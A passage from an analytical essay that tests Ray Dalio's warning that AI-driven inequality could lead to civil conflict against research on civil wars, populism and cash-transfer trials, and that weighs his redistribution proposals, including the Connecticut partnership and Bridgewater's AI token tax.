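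AI shares then fell sharply. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) that the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. This fits Dalio's warning but doesn't confirm his theory. Pringle says the same index lost 77% after the dot-com bubble. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, which fits Dalio's explanation, and about returns on AI spending, which he plays down as a cause. A wave of defaults and forced sales, followed by cuts in spending, would be better evidence for his theory.

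Even a full crash might not lead to the internal conflict Dalio fears. He counts the dot-com bust among his classic cases. The wealth gap was already wide in 2000, but the recession that followed was mild and the political order survived it.

### Do unequal countries have more civil wars?

The best-known test of this question offers little support for Dalio's view. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin compared 161 countries from 1945 to 1999 in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003). They counted 127 civil wars, each of which killed at least 1,000 people. War was much more likely in poor countries, but no more likely in countries with more unequal incomes. An income per person $1,000 lower was associated with 41% higher odds of a war starting in any year. Fearon and Laitin argue that poor states lack the police and soldiers to stop a small rebellion from growing.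 Inequality data for many poor countries are bad, so the null result on inequality isn't conclusive, but the finding on income suggests that a large-scale war in the United States is very unlikely.

Inequality does seem to matter when it divides ethnic groups. Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local economic output. Groups much richer or much poorer than their country's average were more likely to fight the state than groups near the average. Dalio's top 40% and bottom 60% differ from these groups because neither has its own territory and most people don't think of themselves as members of either. The same is true of the young graduates whom AI seems to be hurting most. A gap between races or regions would be more worrying.

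Neither study covers the non-violent breakdown that Dalio usually has in mind. For that, research on voting is more relevant.

### Crises, robots and votes

Dalio's link between downturns and populism has good support, but mainly for financial crises and the far right. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30% on average, for example from 10% of the vote to 13%. Parliaments also became more fragmented, and protests became more common. The far left made no similar gain, and ordinary recessions had no comparable effect. An AI bust would therefore be much more dangerous politically if it brought down banks than if it only made shareholders poorer.

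There is also evidence that automation itself affects how people vote. In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) used data from 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They didn't measure exposure by people's current jobs, because robots may already have pushed some of them out of factory work. Instead, they estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after accounting for attitudes such as nativism and cultural traditionalism.

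Robots mostly threatened industrial workers, though, while AI so far threatens office workers and graduates, who may react differently. People also may not blame the technology. In three survey experiments, Baobao Zhang told American workers about automation's effects on employment (*No Rage Against the Machines*, 2019). The workers came to see automation as a threat to American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade didn't change.

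The step from populism to a refusal to compromise is harder to attribute to economics. Dalio's 2019 charts show members of Congress voting along party lines more than at any time since 1790, while inequality was rising. Two trends rising together in one country are weak evidence that one causes the other. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2022) measured how much people dislike the other side's parties in 12 rich countries over four decades. Dislike grew fastest in the United States but fell in six of the countries. New technology reached all 12, so technology can't be the whole explanation.

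### Reasoning from chosen cases

Dalio began looking for precedents in 1971, when he was a 23-year-old clerk at the New York Stock Exchange. He expected chaos when President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold, but shares soared. He then found that something similar had happened in 1933, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Ray Dalio on Investing, Management, and the Changing World Order*.

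The method works less well for civil wars, because Dalio starts from the wars. For his account of Stage 6, he chose the 29 he believed were most significant and looked at what came before them. Suppose that 45 of 50 civil wars followed a large wealth gap and a bankrupt government. If those conditions occurred 90 times in all, they led to war half the time, but if they occurred 900 times, they led to war only 5% of the time. To know the risk, Dalio would also have to count the times these conditions didn't lead to war, and he doesn't report that number. Fearon and Laitin included peaceful years and found no link between inequality and civil war.

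Some critics dispute the history itself. Stefan Jovanovich, quoted in *Dalio on Populism* (Marino, 2017), called the claim that populism swept most countries between the wars "one of the great howlers of all time." The study actually refers to most *major* countries, but that is still overstated, since its tables include only one French leader from that period, the centre-left prime minister Léon Blum.

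Dalio concedes that his categories are imprecise but says he "won't let imprecision stand in the way" of seeing patterns, and he insists that civil war is not certain. That is reasonable for an investor, who can insure against a disaster without knowing its exact odds. Pringle notes that Bridgewater warned of large financial risks in 2007, but skill at spotting debt crises, which are common and show up quickly in prices, is little reason to trust a figure like 40% for civil war.

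### Opposition to AI crosses party lines

Left and right mostly agree about AI so far, which would be unexpected if it were already feeding a conflict between them. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults agreed with that statement, including majorities of both parties. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). These complaints are more about local harms than about the wealth gap.

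This resembles the populism of the 2017 study, in which ordinary people rebel against an elite, but it lacks the two hostile camps that Dalio's chain requires. Politicians can agree more easily when voters of both parties want the same thing. But voters who agree about a data centre may still disagree about who should pay to support displaced workers, which is the kind of budget fight Dalio worries about. AI can also worsen partisan conflict without becoming a partisan issue itself. For example, the Europeans most exposed to robots moved towards parties that campaigned mainly against immigration.

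## What redistribution does Dalio propose, and could it work?

The second part of Dalio's 2019 essay on Economic Principles sets out how he would handle the budget fight. He thinks capitalists are bad at dividing wealth and socialists are bad at creating it, so a reform has to create wealth and divide it well.

### The 2019 programme

Dalio's programme has five parts. First, the country's leaders would declare the gaps in income, wealth and opportunity a national emergency. Second, they would appoint a bipartisan commission of skilled people to redesign the system. Third, the people in charge would be rewarded or punished according to clear measures of success. The fourth part is redistribution that makes people more productive as well as better off. Finally, the government would coordinate its budget with the Federal Reserve, so that in a downturn new money reached people who would spend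 it. Dalio thinks the Fed could stay independent while doing this.

Dalio would raise more from people at the top, through taxes designed not to disrupt productivity, and earmark the money for people in the middle and at the bottom. He would also tax pollution and causes of bad health, because they impose costs on everyone. Governments, philanthropists and companies would choose and fund projects together, because he thinks people vet a project more carefully when their own money is at stake.

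Dalio proposes "double bottom line" investments, which bring both a social benefit and an economic return. He writes that early childhood education returns about 10–15% a year through better school results, higher earnings and less crime. He also cites an average benefit, across 52 studies, of $14 for every $1 spent on preventive health programmes such as vaccination and help to stop smoking.

Dalio expects such spending to be "largely paid for by the cost savings and income improvements" it creates. But a programme can benefit society by more than it returns to the government. Suppose a programme costs $1,000 and brings $3,000 in benefits, mostly as higher pay for the people it helped. If a quarter of that reaches the government through taxes and savings, it recovers $750. The programme is well worth having, but it still adds $250 to the debt. Dalio blurs this distinction when he describes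 the return on early schooling as savings for the government but includes lifetime benefits to students and society.

AI also makes the return on preschool hard to predict, because much of it depends on what skills will be worth when a child who starts in 2026 looks for a job in the 2040s. Dalio designed the programme for people whom bad schools had left behind, but AI so far seems to be hurting young graduates most. It isn't clear that more schooling would help an accountant whose work software can do more cheaply.

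### What has Dalio added for AI?

Dalio has added very little. In September 2025, according to The Singju Post's transcript, he told Steven Bartlett that there "certainly needs to be a redistribution policy", but not only of money, because "uselessness and money may not be a great combination". He expected people to fight over what to do and worried that they were too fragmented to agree. Lichtenberg noted that Dalio didn't directly mention universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

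A month later, in Riyadh, Dalio called redistribution a "very difficult decision" and advised governments to treat it as "a mechanical, not an ideological thing", Pringle reported. Part of the decision is mechanical, since economists can estimate what a tax would raise and how people would respond. But Dalio then described the choice as who is going to pay and how, and no estimate can settle how much the winners owe the losers. By September 2026 he was still asking how countries would deal with differences in wealth and opportunity, which he counted among "the big questions of our time" in the video that Pringle covered.

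Dalio has left the main design questions open. He hasn't said who would pay beyond "the top", how much they would pay, whether people would receive cash, services, shares or jobs, or what displaced workers would do with their time. One of his 2019 ideas makes that last question harder. He wanted individuals to know whether they were "net contributors or net detractors" to society, and a worker replaced by AI could fall into the second group through no fault of their own.

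Dalio's old firm, Bridgewater, has gone further. In 2026 its current leaders proposed a 35% tax on AI usage, which they estimate could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*. The tax would apply to tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process and AI companies bill for. The government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give the shares to citizens. Divided among about 340 million Americans, $600 billion is roughly $1,800 each.

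In the earlier hypothetical example, a firm paid 5 for software that replaced 20 in wages. A 35% token tax on that software would raise 1.75, which is less than a tenth of the lost wages and too little to stop the firm from replacing the workers. Most of the gain would go to the firm's profit or to lower prices, which a token tax doesn't cover.

The bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) comes closer to addressing Dalio's worry about uselessness. It would also tax tokens, but would spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. That spending would provide jobs as well as services, although not every former office worker could do those jobs or would want to.

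### The Connecticut partnership

Dalio tried the public-private part of his programme in April 2019, the month he published the essay, when he and his wife Barbara pledged $100 million to public education in Connecticut, where they live. The State of Connecticut (2019) announced a partnership that aimed to raise $300 million. The state and the couple's foundation, Dalio Philanthropies, would each pay $20 million a year for five years, and other donors would give the remaining $100 million. The money was mainly for students at risk of not finishing high school.

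The Dalios made their offer on the condition that state disclosure and ethics rules would not apply. Most Democrats in the legislature accepted this over strong Republican objections. In May 2020, less than a year after the partnership's creation, Governor Ned Lamont announced that it would close. CT Mirror reported that an effort by Dalio officials to remove the partnership's chief executive seemed to have finally prompted the closure. She had been in the job about six weeks, according to Inside Philanthropy's *What Went Wrong?*, and state lawmakers hadn't heard about the problem until days later.

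Barbara Dalio blamed "political fighting" and named two Republican leaders. One of them, Themis Klarides, said secrecy had broken public trust "from day one". The Democratic leader of the state senate also called the exemptions a mistake, so the complaint wasn't purely partisan.

The partnership had spent an estimated $25 million on laptops for students who couldn't get online during the pandemic. CT Mirror (2020) reported that between $14 million and $15 million of the state's first $20 million was unspent and due to be returned. Dalio Philanthropies said it would keep its own $100 million commitment, according to WSHU (2020).

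The partnership ended too soon to show whether spending on poor districts works. Its failure does count against Dalio's theory of vetting. He expected donors with money at stake to improve a project, but here the donors' terms helped to end it. Connecticut is also a small, rich state whose governor wanted the scheme to succeed, while a national commission would have to settle much bigger questions between parties that trust each other less.

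### $250 for 300,000 children

In December 2025, the Dalios made another pledge, of $250 each for 300,000 Connecticut children under 10, or $75 million in total, according to Fortune (2025). The children had to live in ZIP codes with a median income below $150,000, which includes many comfortable areas. The money goes into Trump Accounts, savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The government contributes $1,000, but only for children born from 2025 to 2028, so most of the children in the Dalios' group don't qualify.

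Dalio presented the gift as an investment in human capital and hoped that the country could make such investments "in a bipartisan way". Pringle (2025) points out in *Elon Musk says there will be ‘no poverty’ in the future* that the idea has had support from both parties for years. But the law that created these accounts passed without any Democratic votes.

Accounts like these address the right problem, because owning assets would help people if AI moves income from workers to owners. But at a return of 5% a year after inflation, $250 grows to only about $600 in 18 years. An account would need to hold $100,000 to pay out $5,000 a year at that rate. The gift may teach children something about investing, which was part of Dalio's aim, but it is too small to replace a wage.

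Elon Musk objected that nobody will need to save, because AI and robots will bring "universal high income". That assumes the income will be widely shared, which is what Dalio is questioning. Robots could produce plenty for everyone, but if a few people owned them, somebody would still have to decide how everyone else got a share.

### Is money without work harmful?

The largest recent American test of cash payments suggests that money by itself doesn't make many people idle. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported the first results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). The larger payment reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week and labour-market participation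 by two percentage points. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower than the control group's, but they received $11,400 a year more in payments.

So most people went on working. But they spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else, and they didn't move into better jobs or clearly invest more in their skills. That is a respectable result for a programme meant to make poor people's lives easier, but a weak one by Dalio's standard that redistribution should also raise productivity.

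A German trial that reported in 2025 found even less effect on work. It gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years. They worked about 40 hours a week, as much as the control group, and felt more satisfied with their lives. The sample was small, and everyone in it was aged 21 to 40 and lived alone.

Dalio's preference for services over cash gets some support from Baby's First Years, an American trial that gave poor mothers $333 a month from their child's birth. By 2025 its researchers had found no clear effect on the children's development at age four. The payments may have helped the families in other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that any money spent on poor children will pay for itself later.

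None of these trials reproduces mass displacement. The recipients could still find jobs, most of their neighbours were working, and they knew the payments would end. The trials measured whether people given money choose to work less, whereas Dalio is worried about people who want to work but whose skills nobody will pay for.

An old study of the Austrian village of Marienthal comes closer to that situation. Its main employer, a textile factory, closed around 1930, and Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel recorded what followed. Villagers had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs and politics. They were also very poor, because unemployment benefits were low and ran out. The study therefore can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income, and a decent income might have prevented much of the damage.

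Dalio's remarks are consistent with that possibility. In the same interview with Bartlett, he said that of everything researchers have compared across societies, community has the strongest link to happiness, and that money makes little difference above a basic level. Community doesn't have to come from a paid job. His warning about uselessness is a reasonable argument for providing more than cash, but it doesn't justify withholding cash.

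### Can a government in debt afford it?

Dalio says the federal government already spends about $2 trillion a year more than it takes in. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost roughly another $3.2 trillion a year. The same payment to the 11 million workers who McKinsey thinks may have to change occupation would cost $132 billion a year, or about 2% of federal spending. Whether the government could afford Dalio's idea therefore depends heavily on details he hasn't given.

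Economic growth from AI would help pay for redistribution, but perhaps less than one might hope. The US federal government relies heavily on taxes on wages and generally taxes profits more lightly. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, tax revenue could grow more slowly than the economy just when more people need help.

The other option is borrowing, which Dalio has both supported and criticized. In the 2019 essay, he called government borrowing for infrastructure "a good trade", which he thought could return 10–20% a year in economic activity. That is consistent with his complaint about liberals' borrowing only if the projects earn that much. Borrowing to narrow the wealth gap could also push the government closer to bankruptcy, which, combined with a wide gap, is Dalio's warning sign for civil war.

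Taxes are the remaining option, but Dalio sees a danger there too. According to Business Today, he argues against a wealth tax because American households own about $150 trillion but hold less than $5 trillion in cash. A tax of 1–2% would raise $1.5–3 trillion a year (the article gives a lower figure, $1–2 trillion). To pay it, owners would have to sell shares and private businesses, which would push down prices, raise borrowing costs and send capital abroad. So a tax meant to prevent conflict could burst the bubble and cause the downturn Dalio fears.

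But this arithmetic applies to a tax on everyone's wealth, including ordinary families' homes and pensions. A tax on only the very rich would be much smaller. The top 0.1% owned $22.33 trillion in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve figures in Pringle's article, so a 2% tax on them would raise about $450 billion before avoidance. The government could also let people pay in shares, or collect the tax when they sold their assets or died, so few owners would need to sell in a hurry. Valuing private companies and stopping people from moving away would still be hard.

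Bridgewater's token tax would avoid forced sales because companies would pay it out of revenue and the government would be buying shares. But if Dalio is right about the bubble, citizens would be buying shares in AI companies near their peak price. *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) reports other doubts, about whether anyone can meter AI use for tax purposes and whether the share purchases would subsidize the industry.

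### Too timid, or bad for growth?

From the left, Dalio's programme looks timid given the problem he describes. He wants leaders to declare a national emergency but leaves the size of the tax to a commission. Bill Gates, another billionaire, has been more direct. He supports a tax on billionaires and says the main responsibility for inequality "will always rest with governments", according to *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option* (Pringle, 2026).

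Dalio also has an obvious interest in the outcome. Forbes put his fortune at $15.4 billion in late 2025, so a 1% wealth tax would cost him about $154 million a year, twice his one-off gift to Connecticut's children. According to CT Mirror, Connecticut committed $52 million in bonds and tax incentives to his firm, Bridgewater, in 2016. Vincent Candelora, a Republican legislator, made one of the harshest attacks on Dalio's philanthropy, saying the partnership's exemptions made residents little more than "peasants" waiting for the wealthy to "sprinkle" money on their schools.

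Dalio blames the system rather than the rich, and in 2019 he did call for higher taxes on those at the top. His financial interest in avoiding a wealth tax doesn't make his warning wrong that such a tax would force people to sell assets. But his calculation assumes the broadest possible wealth tax, and a narrower one on very rich people like him is easier to defend.

People who favour free markets object that taxing success discourages the invention and investment that make everyone richer. Dalio agrees with much of this. He thinks communism failed because it didn't reward hard work, and he wants taxes that don't reduce productivity. But he argues that high inequality also slows growth, because it wastes the talents of poor children and because rich people spend less of each extra dollar than poor people do.

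The point about talent is stronger. Moving money to people who will spend it helps most in a slump, when shops and factories have spare capacity. A sudden large tax on the top 10%, who do about half of all consumer spending, could cause a downturn unless the government quickly paid the money out again. Early schooling, Dalio's favourite kind of investment, would spread the government's spending over many years.
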